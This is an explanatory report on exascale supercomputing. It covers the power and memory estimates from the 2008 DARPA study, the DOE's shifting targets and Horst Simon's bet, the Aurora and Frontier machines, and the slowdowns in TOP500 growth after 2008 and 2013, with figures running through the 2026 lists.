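The clean-sheet estimate depends on how often the processors find their data nearby. In the design, a core reads one number from its closest cache for every four operations, one from the attached memory chips for every 50, and one from another module for every 164. These rates came from dividing up the power budget, and Kogge warned that real programs always fetch distant data more often.

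The redesigned memory chips matter just as much. At 3 pJ per bit, traffic to the attached chips takes about 4 megawatts across the machine. At the 2008 level of 60 pJ per bit, the same traffic would take about 76 megawatts, more than the rest of the machine.

The design also had only 3.6 petabytes of memory, or 0.0036 bytes for each operation per second, about a hundredth of the usual ratio at the time. The panel itself estimated that an exascale machine would need about 10 petabytes to run HPL in a reasonable time and about 100 petabytes to handle as many kinds of problem as the first petascale machines. *Hardware Evolution Trends of Extreme Scale Computing* (Kogge, 2011) estimated that 30 times as much main memory would at least double the power for memory. That would add about 20 megawatts.

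The panel called its figure a best case and listed other things it had left out. The figure did not include error correction for memory, which would have added about 12 percent to the power for storing and transferring data. It also omitted the power for distributing the clock signal, checking whether a number is in the cache, and running spare cores. The exaflop/s was a theoretical peak, so the machine would have run HPL at less than one exaflop/s.

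The report's way of counting operations makes the design look less efficient than it was. The panel counted a "fused multiply-add", in which a circuit multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step, as one operation, while the TOP500 counts it as two. By the TOP500's rule, the 583 racks would have had a peak of about 2 exaflop/s, and a machine half that size would have reached one exaflop/s on about 34 megawatts. The true power would be slightly higher, because the panel's register estimate covers only two inputs and a fused multiply-add has three. That is still well above 20 megawatts, but the gap is much smaller than under the panel's count.

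### What the panel concluded

The panel could not find any combination of mature technologies that would deliver enough performance at the desired power for any of the three sizes. It named energy as the most pervasive of four obstacles and thought the energy used to move and store data might be harder to reduce than the energy used for arithmetic. The other obstacles were memory capacity, reliability, and the possible need for programs to keep more than a billion threads running at once.

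The panel based this finding on existing trends and thought that research might still change the outcome. It recommended a three-phase program to explore new architectures, demonstrate solutions to the hardest problems, and build slices of a complete system. The schedule assumed that industry would see the value of the new technologies by 2010 and could then plan products for 2015.

Kogge was blunter in 2011, writing that the practical exaflops machine DARPA was hoping for "just wasn't going to be attainable by 2015" and might not be possible in the foreseeable future. In 2022, the year Frontier entered the list, he summed up the report's answer as "Yes, but…". Both statements can be fair accounts of the study, because the panel did design a machine with a peak of an exaflop/s from silicon it expected to be available, but the design needed 83 more racks than allowed and more than three times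 the power allowed.

Kogge also used "practical" to mean useful to programmers. He noted in his article that realistic applications typically used 5 to 10 percent of a supercomputer's peak speed, and he expected this share to fall as the number of cores rose. A machine with a thousand times the peak speed might therefore do only 10 to 100 times as much useful work.

### From 67 to 500 megawatts

In the same article, Kogge mentioned a later study that put the power of the clean-sheet machine at about 500 megawatts. A calculation in his April 2011 slides gives nearly the same result and shows how the figure can be so large.

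Kogge first estimated the energy needed to fetch data from each level of the machine, including every wire, router and chip boundary along the way. The arithmetic itself takes about 10 pJ, while a fetch takes 39 pJ from the closest cache, 385 pJ from a cache elsewhere on the chip, 1,380 pJ from the attached memory chips and 13,819 pJ from another module.

He then followed Linpack's elimination step, which adds one row of the equations, multiplied by a factor, to another. His example covers 352 entries, or 704 operations:

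| Step | Accesses | pJ each | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read factors and the first row from another module | 8 | 13,819 | 33% |
| Read the second row from attached memory | 88 | 1,380 | 36% |
| Return the results to attached memory | 88 | 891 | 23% |
| Read from and write to the closest cache | 616 | 39 | 7% |

The total energy is 334,656 pJ, and one percent of the accesses use a third of it. The total works out to 475 pJ per operation, so a machine running at one exaflop/s would draw 475 megawatts.

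The higher number comes mostly from assuming that the machine uses main memory more often. Each access to attached memory in this example transfers four entries, so the program moves one number to or from the memory chips for every operation. The 2008 design allowed for one number for every 50 operations.

For HPL, 475 megawatts is probably too high. The example uses the textbook method, which fetches every row again each time it eliminates an unknown. HPL works on blocks of the table and updates each entry many times before returning it to memory, so it moves far less data per operation. The estimate is more realistic for programs that can't reuse their data.

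DARPA's follow-up program, Ubiquitous High Performance Computing, started in 2010. In its request for information, DARPA had asked for 50 GF/W from a complete system and 80 GF/W from a single module. The module target allows 12.5 pJ per operation, barely more than the arithmetic itself uses. Kogge concluded in 2009 that a module meeting this target would have no energy left for memory references.

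### The JASON review of 2013

JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the exascale plans for the Department of Energy and its nuclear weapons agency. In *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013), the group was more hopeful about the headline goal. It thought someone could probably build a machine with a peak of one exaflop/s on 20 megawatts within six to ten years, between 2019 and 2023.

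Most of the difference from the DARPA study comes from the date. JASON found that all of the 2008 report's observations about the state of technology still held, but it was considering a machine for about 2020. In the DARPA panel's table, the energy for an operation at low voltage falls from 10.6 pJ in the generation chosen for 2015 to 3.7 pJ in the 2019 generation. If every other part of the clean-sheet machine had improved equally, its power would have fallen from 67.7 to about 24 megawatts. This estimate is optimistic because the energy for long wires and links between racks falls more slowly.

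According to the same review, delivering one 64-bit number from memory for every operation at exascale would take 1.3 gigawatts with the processors and memory of the time. JASON expected this to fall to 320 megawatts by 2020, or 320 pJ for each number delivered. At that rate, a 20-megawatt machine that used all its power to fetch data from memory could fetch only one number for every 16 operations.

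JASON therefore expected that such a machine would perform well only on programs that keep most of their data in caches and need little memory overall. Many of the department's programs were not like this, including some for maintaining the nuclear stockpile. Cost limited memory size. At a projected $1 per gigabyte in 2020, one byte for each operation per second would cost about $1 billion, while the department usually spent $100 million to $200 million on a complete machine. JASON considered 50 petabytes realistic, almost 14 times as much as in the DARPA design.

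The group advised the department to aim first for machines that sustained 1, 10 and then 100 petaflop/s on at most 5 megawatts, with more memory and bandwidth than manufacturers were planning. The 100-petaflop/s machine would need at least 20 GF/W, less than half the efficiency of the exascale goal, but it would have to reach this on the department's own workloads.

### Accelerators and stacked memory

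A paper design can show which part pushes a machine over its power budget, as long as the designers have included the right parts. But designers can't account for inventions that nobody has proposed, or predict which chips other customers will pay manufacturers to develop. For example, none of the three designs in the 2008 report combined ordinary processors with accelerators.

Kogge and David Resnick of Sandia National Laboratories filled the gap in later updates. *Yearly Update* (Kogge and Resnick, 2013) kept the goal of 20 pJ per operation and added a "hybrid" class, in which a chip with very many arithmetic units and a small, fast memory works alongside a conventional processor. Kogge and Resnick traced this class to Roadrunner and to the later merging of graphics processors with ordinary computing. Roadrunner was already under contract when the panel wrote its report. Its accelerator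 chips originated in game systems, so a market with little connection to supercomputing had paid for much of their development.

The 2013 update also described a class of machines that stack memory, routing and processing chips on top of each other. Data then travels a very short distance through the stack instead of crossing a circuit board. This greatly reduces the energy needed to move data, which was the largest use of power in the earlier designs. The DARPA panel had also considered stacking, but it based its 67-megawatt estimate on a design with memory chips on conventional circuit boards.

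The new classes did not immediately lead to a new power estimate. *Yearly Update* (Kogge and Resnick, 2014) added benchmarks and more material on stacked chips, but the energy model had "taken longer than expected to get right". Projections for large systems still used the 2008 scaling rules.

Two members of the original panel continued to work on the problem in industry. Dally became chief scientist of Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics processors, a type of accelerator that his 2008 design lacked. Shekhar Borkar of Intel gave a talk in May 2013, *Exascale Computing: a fact or a fiction?*, which covered computation, memory, interconnect, resilience and software. It included a roadmap in which successive thousandfold gains in speed took 12, 11 and 10 years (Borkar 2013). Counted from Roadrunner in 2008, the last step would end in 2018.

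## Official targets and expert predictions, 2007 to 2022

The US Department of Energy (DOE) also planned for an exascale machine in 2018, with a set price and power limit. Over the next six years, the target date slipped by about five years. It moved earlier only when the DOE started buying particular machines, one of which arrived six years later than originally scheduled.

### From 2018 to 2023 and back to 2021

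In 2007 Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Rick Stevens of Argonne and Thomas Zacharia of Oak Ridge organized "town hall" meetings on what scientists could do with an exascale computer. Three years later the Department of Energy had a steering committee and a table of targets, which Seager (2010) presented in *Exascale Applications and Technologies for DOE Mission Needs*. The table started from a machine with a peak of 2 petaflop/s on 6 megawatts. It called for 200 petaflop/s on 15 megawatts in "2015" and one exaflop/s on 20 megawatts in "2018", and the quotation marks around the years are in the original table.

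The first step required a 40-fold gain in efficiency in five years, and the second required less than a fourfold gain in three years. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, the 200-petaflop Summit arrived in 2018. Frontier followed in 2022. The program therefore reached the first step three years late and fell only one more year behind on the second.

| Stated | Target year | Power | Price per machine |
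|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2018 | 20 MW | $200 million |
| 2013 | 2020 | about 20 MW | $200 million |
| about 2016 | 2023 to 2025 | 20 to 30 MW | – |
| April 2018 | 2021 | – | $400 million to $600 million |
| October 2020 | 2021 | 30 to 40 MW | over $500 million |

The 2013 price is Jack Dongarra's estimate, reported in HPCwire's *Experts Discuss the Future of Supercomputers* (2013), and covers only the machine. The next revision came with the new Exascale Computing Project, which aimed for at least two machines in 2023, according to The Next Platform. The project also redefined success as a "capable" exascale system, which had to solve science problems 50 times as fast as Titan and Sequoia, the 20-petaflop machines of 2012, or solve problems 50 times as complex. Fifty times 20 petaflop/s is one exaflop/s, but the gain now had to be demonstrated in real programs.

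In 2010 exascale was expected in 2018, and in about 2016 it was expected around 2023. The date returned to 2021 because Aurora, a machine that Argonne had already ordered, was redesigned. In April 2018, Physics Today's *DOE steps further toward exascale computing* gave a schedule of 2021 for Argonne, 2022 for Oak Ridge and 2023 for Lawrence Livermore.

By late 2020 Oak Ridge also expected Frontier in 2021. Rogers, in *So… You want to install an exscale supercomputer?*, dates the first delivery to September 2021, but the HPL run to May 2022 and full production to March 2023.

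### Why 20 megawatts

The steering committee set the power limit at 20 megawatts to keep the total cost of ownership manageable. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* puts the cost of running one megawatt for a year at $1 million, even with the cheapest US electricity. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone costs about $440,000, and cooling and power distribution account for the rest. The paper calls the limit "movable", though at great cost and design risk.

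Al Geist, who directed the Frontier project, later gave the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility a simpler explanation for the 20-megawatt limit. He said the department did not want to spend more on electricity than on the computer. In about 2009 a supercomputer cost $100 million and lasted five years, which left $20 million a year for electricity, enough for 20 megawatts. This can't be the only origin of the limit, because DARPA had given its panel the same number in 2007. It also doesn't match the department's plan, since the same rule would allow 40 megawatts for a $200 million machine.

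Buildings were the other constraint. Seager's slides list the power of Livermore's large machines, from an eighth of a megawatt in 1996 to 8 megawatts planned for Sequoia in 2011. Over those years the laboratory had to double a building's capacity three times and put up one new building.

Other planners set different power limits. William Dally, who designed DARPA's clean-sheet machine, told the LSU Center for Computation and Technology that many people regarded 50 megawatts as the practical upper limit. Japan's planners chose 30 megawatts for their next large machine. The DARPA panel's 67-megawatt design was physically possible, but at $1 million per megawatt it would have cost $67 million a year to run.

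The wording of the limit also changed. In 2010 the limit applied to the whole machine, but Geist describes it as 20 megawatts *per exaflop*, which would allow a machine with a peak of 2 exaflop/s to draw 40 megawatts. By October 2020, Frontier's builders expected it to draw 30 to 40 megawatts, according to insideHPC's *Getting to Exascale*.

### Simon's bet against 2019

In 2010 Simon bet Thomas Lippert, head of the supercomputing center at Jülich in Germany, $1,000 that nobody would have an exascale machine by 2019. They doubled the stakes at a conference in Hamburg in June 2011. Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future* reports that Simon's reasons then were mainly political. US agencies ran separate projects that were hard to coordinate, and the $126 million the Obama administration had earmarked for advanced computing left too little for developing the technology.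 "Everyone is talking about exascale but nobody is doing anything about it," Simon told the audience. The national laboratories' own efforts support his complaint, since they formed and abandoned several exascale alliances in those years.

By May 2013 Simon also had a technical case, which he presented in two talks titled "Why we need exascale and why we won't get there by 2020". Bashor (2014), in *Horst Simon*, records the argument. Simon was one of the four editors of the TOP500, but he rejected extending the list's trend line, as his fellow editor Hans Meuer had done a year earlier to forecast exascale in 2019. Simon argued that this method had worked while Moore's law and growing parallelism drove performance, but that computing now faced a fundamental change in technology. Three types of machine were competing: those with powerful conventional processors, many simple low-power cores,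 or accelerators. Nobody knew which would lead to exascale, and a laboratory that chose wrongly would force its users to rewrite their programs more than once.

Power was the largest obstacle. Simon said the best machines used 1 to 2 megawatts per petaflop/s, which would mean 1 to 2 gigawatts for an exaflop/s. He regarded the recent improvement in efficiency as a one-time gain from the switch to accelerators and simple cores: "There is no more magic – we're maxed out."

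He also warned that an HPL run at exascale would take five to six days. That is consistent with the department's planned machine, which would have up to 64 petabytes of memory. A square matrix of 8-byte numbers that fills 64 petabytes has about 89 million rows, and solving the corresponding linear system takes (2/3) × (8.9 × 10^7)^3, or 4.8 × 10^23 operations. At one exaflop/s, that takes five and a half days. A site can shorten the run by choosing a smaller problem, so the run time was only an inconvenience.

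For the bet, Simon defined exascale as a No. 1 system with an Rmax above one exaflop/s and set the deadline at November 2019. He won easily, as Summit led that month's list at about a seventh of the required speed. TOP500 put the combined speed of all 500 machines at 1.65 exaflop/s. Frontier met the definition two and a half years after the deadline.

His technical reasons proved less accurate than his date. Efficiency kept rising, largely through later generations of accelerators. In 2021, Geist described the path to Frontier as "very incremental steps", with no need for the exotic technology that people had expected. Simon also offered to bet that all the top ten machines would use accelerators by 2015, but Sequoia, Mira and Japan's K computer, which had none, were still in the top ten at the end of that year.

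The budget argument has more support. Stevens told Congress in 2013 that large systems took about five years from design to deployment, and Frontier took just over five from the draft request for bids to full production. On that schedule, a machine for 2018 would have needed a request in about 2013. The department issued its draft in December 2017, too late for a machine in 2018 or 2020. But it may have waited until manufacturers had something suitable to sell, so the schedule doesn't settle whether money or technology caused the delay.

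### The case for an early date

Two weeks after Simon's talks, Stevens testified that "all of us who are working in this community" believed exascale would be a reality by the end of the decade. But Simon, who had organized the town halls with him, had just publicly argued the opposite. In *Statement of Rick Stevens*, Stevens (2013) explained that solving the power problem would require processors and memory to become 50 times as efficient. Industry was on course for a factor of 5, and research would have to supply the other factor of 10. Preliminary work suggested that redesigning processors alone could yield up to a factor of 20.

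A 50-fold reduction to 20 megawatts implies a starting point of one gigawatt, the lower end of Simon's range. The two men therefore agreed on the size of the problem but disagreed about whether engineers would solve it. Both started from a rather pessimistic figure. Titan, then the No. 1 system, ran at about 18 petaflop/s, and *Slimming Down Supercomputers* (DOE Office of Science, 2016) gives its power use as about 8 megawatts. At that efficiency, an exaflop/s would have needed about 450 megawatts, so the required reduction was closer to 22-fold.

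Lippert was optimistic because the European Union had just funded three exascale research projects, Mont-Blanc, CRESTA and DEEP, and a shared European infrastructure for large machines was taking shape. He thought this could lead to an exascale machine by 2019.

Another argument for moving quickly was that waiting might not make the machine cheaper. Snir, Gropp and Kogge (2011), in *Exascale Research*, accepted most of the sceptics' points. They expected development costs in the billions of dollars and cited Kogge's later estimate of more than 400 megawatts. But they expected silicon chips to stop improving in the mid-2020s, with no replacement ready. A government that declined to build an exascale machine by the early 2020s might therefore have to wait several decades. Their date was the end of the 2010s or the beginning of the 2020s, which is loose enough to include 2022.

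Forecasts improved once people could base them on designs and orders. In June 2017 Al Gara, Intel's chief exascale architect, said that a system took four to five years from concept to delivery and that he expected exascale on that time scale, as The Next Platform (2017) reported. Frontier entered the list five years later. In early 2021, with Frontier already on order, 35 forecasters predicted the top speed on the November 2022 list in Metaculus' *What will the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer* (2021). Their median was 1.34 exaflop/s, with the middle half of forecasts between 1.06 and 1.58, and the actual top speed was 1.1.

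### Targets as requests for money

The word "exascale" was part of a funding strategy. Simon recalled that the town hall organizers had not wanted to call the initiative that because they saw the real task as managing new architectures, parallelism and power. Ray Orbach, then head of the department's Office of Science, thought the word would make the idea easier for Congress to understand and support. The initiative became a race to a fixed number, and Simon feared that people would call it a failure if it fell short, however much good science it produced.

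The department's outside advisers, the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee, also doubted that one machine could meet the targets of both 20 megawatts and 128 petabytes of memory. The committee's *Exascale Computing Initiative Review* (2015) advised treating both numbers as aspirations and reserving firm requirements for what applications needed.

Advocates had reason to name an early date, since a machine 15 years away is hard to fund. The sceptics weren't neutral either. In his talk, Simon argued for exascale as well as against the schedule, and he blamed Congress for insufficient funding. A date in an advocate's plan is better read as the earliest its supporters thought possible if the money came on time.

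Setting such a target can also help bring about the result. The department challenged manufacturers to reach 20 megawatts per exaflop and paid six companies more than $300 million over eight years to work on it, according to Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021). Similarly, Gara observed that warnings about power had frightened computing centers into expanding their supply so quickly that, in a decade of bidding, "We have run out of dollars before we have run out of power." A trend line does not influence budgets in this way, so meeting a funded target is weaker evidence of foresight than an equally accurate forecast from someone who had no part in the spending.

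### Aurora, from 180 petaflop/s to exascale

Aurora began as a step toward exascale. In 2015 the department announced a $200 million investment in the machine. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Introducing Aurora* scheduled it for 2018. Intel, the main contractor, promised a peak of 180 petaflop/s and 18 times the speed of Argonne's existing machine, Mira, for 2.7 times the energy, or nearly seven times the energy efficiency.

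Aurora's original design depended on Knights Hill, a planned processor with many cores. By June 2017 Argonne was renegotiating the contract, and Intel canceled the chip later that year. The Department of Energy decided to turn Aurora into an exascale system for 2021 rather than take a smaller machine late. This moved the planned date for the first US exascale machine two years ahead of the Exascale Computing Project's schedule.

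The new design relied on an Intel accelerator called Ponte Vecchio, and by October 2020 Intel's trouble producing it had delayed Aurora again. Exascale Computing Project (2024) dates Aurora to 2024. Aurora passed one exaflop/s on HPL six years after its first planned delivery date and three years after its second. Its peak performance was 11 times that of the original plan.

Aurora's delays did not determine when the United States reached exascale, because the department had planned for at least two machines with different architectures. Frontier, which used AMD chips, overtook Aurora even though the 2018 schedule had put it a year behind. A forecast for the first exascale machine depended less on any one supplier than a forecast for a particular machine, because only one of the projects had to succeed. Livermore's El Capitan, which also used AMD chips, was due in 2023, but the project's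 2024 brochure said it would come online in 2025.

### Japan, China and Europe

Japan came closest to its target date, but with a machine slower than exascale. According to ADMIN's *The Road to End-of-Scale*, the science ministry committed in 2013 to a next-generation supercomputer by 2020. Fugaku, the successor to the K computer, took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2020, at less than half an exaflop/s. The US advisory committee had already described the planned machine as "pre-exascale" in 2015.

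Stevens told Congress that China had announced a goal of exascale by 2018. China's first exascale machine on the TOP500, LineShine, appeared in 2026. China had built other exascale machines by 2025 but hadn't submitted them, so the list can't show how late the country was. Europe's first exascale machine was JUPITER, at Lippert's own center in Jülich, which came six years after his bet's deadline. NVIDIA (2025) lists JUPITER among the machines used by that year's Gordon Bell finalists.

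### What the machines cost

The 2010 plan allowed $200 million for a machine with a peak of one exaflop/s. Frontier and El Capitan each cost about $500 million, according to The Next Platform. Frontier exceeded the planned amount partly because it is larger, with a peak of about two exaflop/s, so it cost about $250 million per exaflop/s. Neither the planned budget nor the reported prices include the research payments to manufacturers.

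The cost of electricity fell relative to the price of the machine. Under the 2010 plan, five years of power at 20 megawatts would have cost $100 million, half the machine's price. For El Capitan, The Next Platform estimated that five years of power at 30 megawatts would cost $150 million, or 30 percent of the purchase price. Under Geist's rule against spending more on electricity than on the computer, a $500 million machine could have drawn 100 megawatts.

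## Measured speed: how TOP500 growth slowed after 2008 and 2013

Growth in TOP500 performance had been slowing for more than a decade when the first exascale machines joined the list. The Next Platform (2019) dates the first slowdown to June 2008, when the speed of the No. 500 system grew slightly less than usual. Growth in the combined speed of all 500 systems slowed in June 2013. By November 2026, the fastest listed machine ran at about a seventieth of the speed expected if growth had continued at the pre-2008 rate.

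### The bends of 2008 and 2013

In their 2015 review of the TOP500 list, Strohmaier and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the speeds of the first, last and average systems. These speeds grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008. After that, the speed of the No. 500 system grew by a factor of only 1.55 a year, and growth in the average system's speed slowed similarly from 2013.

Compounding makes the difference large. Over 11 years,

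1.91^11 ≈ 1,230, but 1.55^11 ≈ 124

so a thousandfold gain became roughly a hundredfold one. The editors had only seven years of slower growth to work with and extrapolated the other four.

Later data support their figure. In the slides for the June 2018 list, Strohmaier gives the speed of the No. 500 system as 422 megaflop/s in June 1993 and 716 teraflop/s in June 2018. If that speed grew by a factor of 1.91 a year for the first 15 years, it must have grown by a factor of about 1.59 a year for the next ten.

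The speed of the No. 1 system rose too unevenly to date its slowdown precisely, but its rapid growth clearly lasted longer than growth at the bottom of the list. China's Tianhe-2 took first place in June 2013 with 33.9 petaflop/s, while growth by a factor of 1.91 a year from Roadrunner's speed would have given only 26. The top was therefore still ahead of the old trend five years after the bottom of the list had slowed. This helps explain why forecasters who extended the No. 1 trend in 2012 saw no reason to change their date for exascale. Over the next five years, the top speed grew by a factor of only 1.29 a year, reaching 122.3 petaflop/s with Summit.

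Some observers at first blamed the slowdown on the recession that began in 2007, which cut company and government spending. But growth stayed slow long after the economy recovered.

### Sockets and speed per socket

A machine's speed is its number of sockets times the speed of each, so its annual growth factor is the product of the growth factors of those two quantities. To measure the two separately, Strohmaier and colleagues looked only at the new systems on each list and left out machines with accelerators, vector processors or SIMD processors (which apply one instruction to many data items at once). In the remaining systems, a socket is roughly the same kind of part from year to year.

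| | Until 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in sockets per machine, per year | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| Growth in speed per socket, per year | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Product of the two | 1.87 | 1.55 |
| Growth observed on the list | 1.91 | 1.55 (No. 500) |
| Gain in sockets over 11 years | 16-fold | 2-fold |
| Gain in speed per socket over 11 years | 60-fold | 60-fold |
| Combined gain over 11 years | about 980-fold | about 125-fold |

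Processors improved as quickly after 2008 as before, because additional cores made up for the stagnant speed of each core. Processor performance grew by a factor of 1.45 a year, slightly below the 1.59 of Moore's law. The list had outpaced Moore's law only because each new machine contained many more processors than the last. When growth in the number of processors nearly stopped, an eightfold gain over 11 years was lost.

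The products agree well with the observed growth, although the observed rates cover every kind of system and the socket counts cover only new machines without accelerators. Such machines were a reasonable proxy for the bottom of the list in 2015. They would be a poor one now, since ServerNews counts 291 systems (58 percent) with accelerators on the November 2026 list.

The breakdown also stops short of a cause. It shows that buyers stopped adding sockets at the old rate, but not why.

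### Dennard scaling and buyers' budgets

In a June 2019 talk reported by The Next Platform, Strohmaier blamed the slowdown on the end of Dennard scaling. Buyers had come to expect a large gain in speed for the same money, and when that gain shrank, two groups of buyers reacted differently.

Companies own many of the machines near the bottom of the list, and they watch the ratio of price to performance closely. Some kept their old systems, and others spent the same budget on a less powerful machine than they would otherwise have bought, so performance growth at the bottom of the list slowed almost at once. National laboratories and other large public centers have fairly stable annual budgets, so they could save for an extra year or two and then buy a proportionally larger machine. This kept the list's total performance growing. By 2013 they could no longer stretch the time between purchases.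 They also needed more memory, storage and network capacity, which add little to an HPL score.

Several observations fit this account. Growth slowed for the last-ranked system before it slowed for the list's total speed, as expected. The average age of a system on the list rose from 7.6 months to more than 15 between 2008 and 2013. The fastest machines also began to supply a larger share of the total speed, and this trend has continued. The top ten supplied 37 percent in June 2018 and half in November 2026.

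The 2015 numbers nevertheless seem to contradict it. If speed per socket kept growing by a factor of 1.45 a year through 2008, the end of Dennard scaling did not slow down the processors on sale, and buyers had no slowdown to react to.

The two can be reconciled if a socket became worse value even while its HPL speed kept rising. This is plausible because HPL favors chips with many cores. Doubling the clock rate makes nearly every program run twice as fast, but doubling the number of cores helps only programs that can divide their work among them, which HPL does very well. A company running ordinary software would have gained less than a factor of 1.45 a year from new processors, and the TOP500 data would not show it.

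The other reason is cost. Without Dennard scaling, each increase in speed per socket needs more power and cooling, so a fixed budget covers fewer additional sockets. Two Chinese record holders, built ten years apart and without accelerators, allow a rough check. Sunway TaihuLight took first place in June 2016. LineShine, the present No. 1, has 22,680 nodes with two processors each, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026).

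| | TaihuLight, 2016 | LineShine, 2026 | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sockets | 40,960 | 45,360 | 1.01 |
| HPL speed per socket | 2.27 teraflop/s | 48.5 teraflop/s | 1.36 |
| HPL speed of the machine | 93 petaflop/s | 2,198 petaflop/s | 1.37 |
| System power per socket | 376 watts | 931 watts | 1.09 |

Practically all of the growth came from faster sockets, and each socket, with its share of memory and network, draws two and a half times as much power. Two machines are too few to establish a trend, but this is what one would expect from the 2015 breakdown, with growth in the number of sockets even closer to zero.

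Evidence on prices supports the same conclusion. Dongarra said in his talk *A Not So Simple Matter of Software* that greater performance now requires more money and that transistors are getting more expensive. According to The Next Platform's *Testing The Mettle Of The Top Supercomputing Iron On Earth*, the performance of the largest machines has risen faster than their cost, but the cost is still rising too fast. The article attributes this to the end of Dennard scaling, slower progress in transistors and more expensive chips. Both sources are mainly about the top of the list, though, and the 2008 slowdown was at the bottom. The TOP500 does not publish prices, so it can't be used to check how much performance buyers of small systems got for their money that year.

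Cost could also explain the slowdown, with or without Dennard scaling. If the price of a socket and its share of the machine had stayed the same, the earlier 16-fold growth in sockets would have required a buyer to spend 16 times as much after 11 years. Few institutions could have kept that up for long.

The timing counts somewhat against this alternative. Buyers would have reached their budget limits in different years, so growth should have slowed gradually, but Strohmaier called the change at the bottom of the list "a real clean break". The failure of Dennard scaling and the recession both came at about the right time. The recession may well have triggered the change, and higher costs per socket would explain why growth did not recover. The speed data can't separate these causes further.

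### Power limits, older machines and the wait for exascale

In *TOP500 Meanderings*, Feldman (2017) found "no definitive cause" for the slowdown but suggested several possible causes, chiefly power. The largest power draw of any machine on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 megawatts in 2017 (the article misprints these as kilowatts). A center that already uses all the power its building can supply must construct a larger building, wait for more efficient hardware or rent capacity elsewhere, all of which delay its next purchase.

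Power limits are a plausible explanation for the slowdown at the largest sites, but a weaker one for the bottom of the list, which slowed first. Feldman noted that power use had risen less in the middle of the list than at the top. A new entry-level machine now needs very little power. KAIROS in Toulouse, ranked 446th in June 2026, runs at 3.05 petaflop/s on 46 kilowatts. Power limits may have contributed to the 2013 slowdown, but probably not much to the one in 2008.

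Feldman also pointed to older machines. The time an average system spent on the list had tripled since 2008 and was about double its historical average. Keeping machines longer certainly lowers the speeds on the list, but a single increase in age lowers them only once. If the average age rises by 7.6 months and then stays there, the list looks as it would have looked 7.6 months earlier. At the old growth rate, that costs a factor of

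1.91^(7.6/12) ≈ 1.5

Between 2008 and 2018, the performance of the No. 500 system grew by a factor of 1.55 a year. Had it grown by 1.91 a year, the system would have been about 8 times faster by 2018. The average age of systems on the list seemed to have leveled off at a little over 15 months by 2013, yet growth did not pick up again. Ageing is better understood as one result of buyers holding back than as a separate cause of the slowdown.

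In November 2019, the top ten had not changed in six months, and the fastest new machine ranked only 25th. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* suggested another possible reason. Smaller centers were putting off purchases because several untested designs were about to compete at exascale, and a university had little to gain from buying one before the national laboratories had tried it.

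The article noted that such waiting could not explain a slowdown that began in 2008. It predicted that the exascale machines would bring a surge in new systems, probably a short one. If buyers had been holding back money, the growth should be visible after 2022, but it isn't at the bottom of the list. The entry level rose from 1.14 petaflop/s in November 2019 to 2.857 in November 2026, a factor of only 1.14 a year. The combined speed of the 495 systems below the top five grew by a factor of about 1.39 a year over the same period, no faster than the whole list grew between 2014 and 2018. Some centers may have waited, but the effect on the curves was small.

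### The lists of June and November 2026

LineShine entered the list at No. 1 in June 2026. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes it as the first listed system to sustain more than two exaflop/s using only CPUs, the general-purpose processors that other exascale machines combine with accelerators. Each of its LX2 chips has 304 cores with built-in circuits for multiplying matrices, so the processor itself does the work of an accelerator. Dongarra reports that development of the hardware began in 2023 but does not identify the chip's manufacturer.

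LineShine's HPL run solved a system of 37.6 million equations. The usual formula gives 3.56 × 10^22 operations for a system that size, which would take about four and a half hours at 2.198 exaflop/s. The matrix would have filled 11.3 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory. Horst Simon's 2013 warning that an exascale run would last five to six days assumed a machine with several times as much memory, more than any machine built so far.

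No other large Chinese system followed in November. TOP500 (2026) reported 27 new systems, the fewest ever "by a wide margin". Until 2012, lists averaged about 190 new systems, enough to replace the whole list in 16 months. At 27 every half year, it would take more than nine years.

The table compares the latest figures with those on Strohmaier's slides from June 2018, eight years and five months earlier.

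| Series | June 2018 | November 2026 | Annual growth factor | Gain in 11 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 122.3 petaflop/s | 2.198 exaflop/s | 1.41 | 44-fold |
| Sum of all 500 | 1.21 exaflop/s | 19.57 exaflop/s | 1.39 | 38-fold |
| No. 500 | 716 teraflop/s | 2.857 petaflop/s | 1.18 | 6-fold |

All three factors are well below 1.55, so even the hundredfold gain that Strohmaier and colleagues projected in 2015 now looks optimistic. The figure for No. 1 depends a little on the choice of lists, because the record rises in steps. It is 1.43 if the period ends in June 2026, when LineShine arrived, and 1.44 if it ends in November 2025, with El Capitan. The sum grows more smoothly and gives nearly the same result. Ludwig and Frauen (2022), in *Measuring Performance in Geoscience Apps*, marked two slopes on a chart of the list's history, one for a thousandfold gain in 11 years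 and one for the same gain in 21. The second slope is a factor of 1.39 a year, which matches the growth of the sum since 2018.

A few machines account for much of the recent growth in the TOP500 sum. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the sum rose by 3.75 exaflop/s, to 18.74. Two machines, LineShine and HPC7, which belongs to the Italian energy company Eni, supplied 2.77 exaflop/s of that increase. In the following half year, the sum rose by only 0.83 exaflop/s, of which South Korea's new HANGANG system supplied 0.34.

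The slow growth of the No. 500 system is the most surprising figure in the table. Its performance still grew by a factor of 1.63 a year from 2015 to 2018 and by about 1.39 a year from then until November 2019. In the seven years since, it has grown by only 1.14 a year, a third slowdown after those of 2008 and 2013.

Part of this third bend comes from a change in who submits results. China had 227 systems on the list in November 2019, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 on the latest list. To make the list, a machine outside China had to be among the 273 fastest non-Chinese machines in 2019, but now needs only to be among the fastest 482. This change would have slowed the rise in the entry level even if buyers elsewhere had changed nothing.

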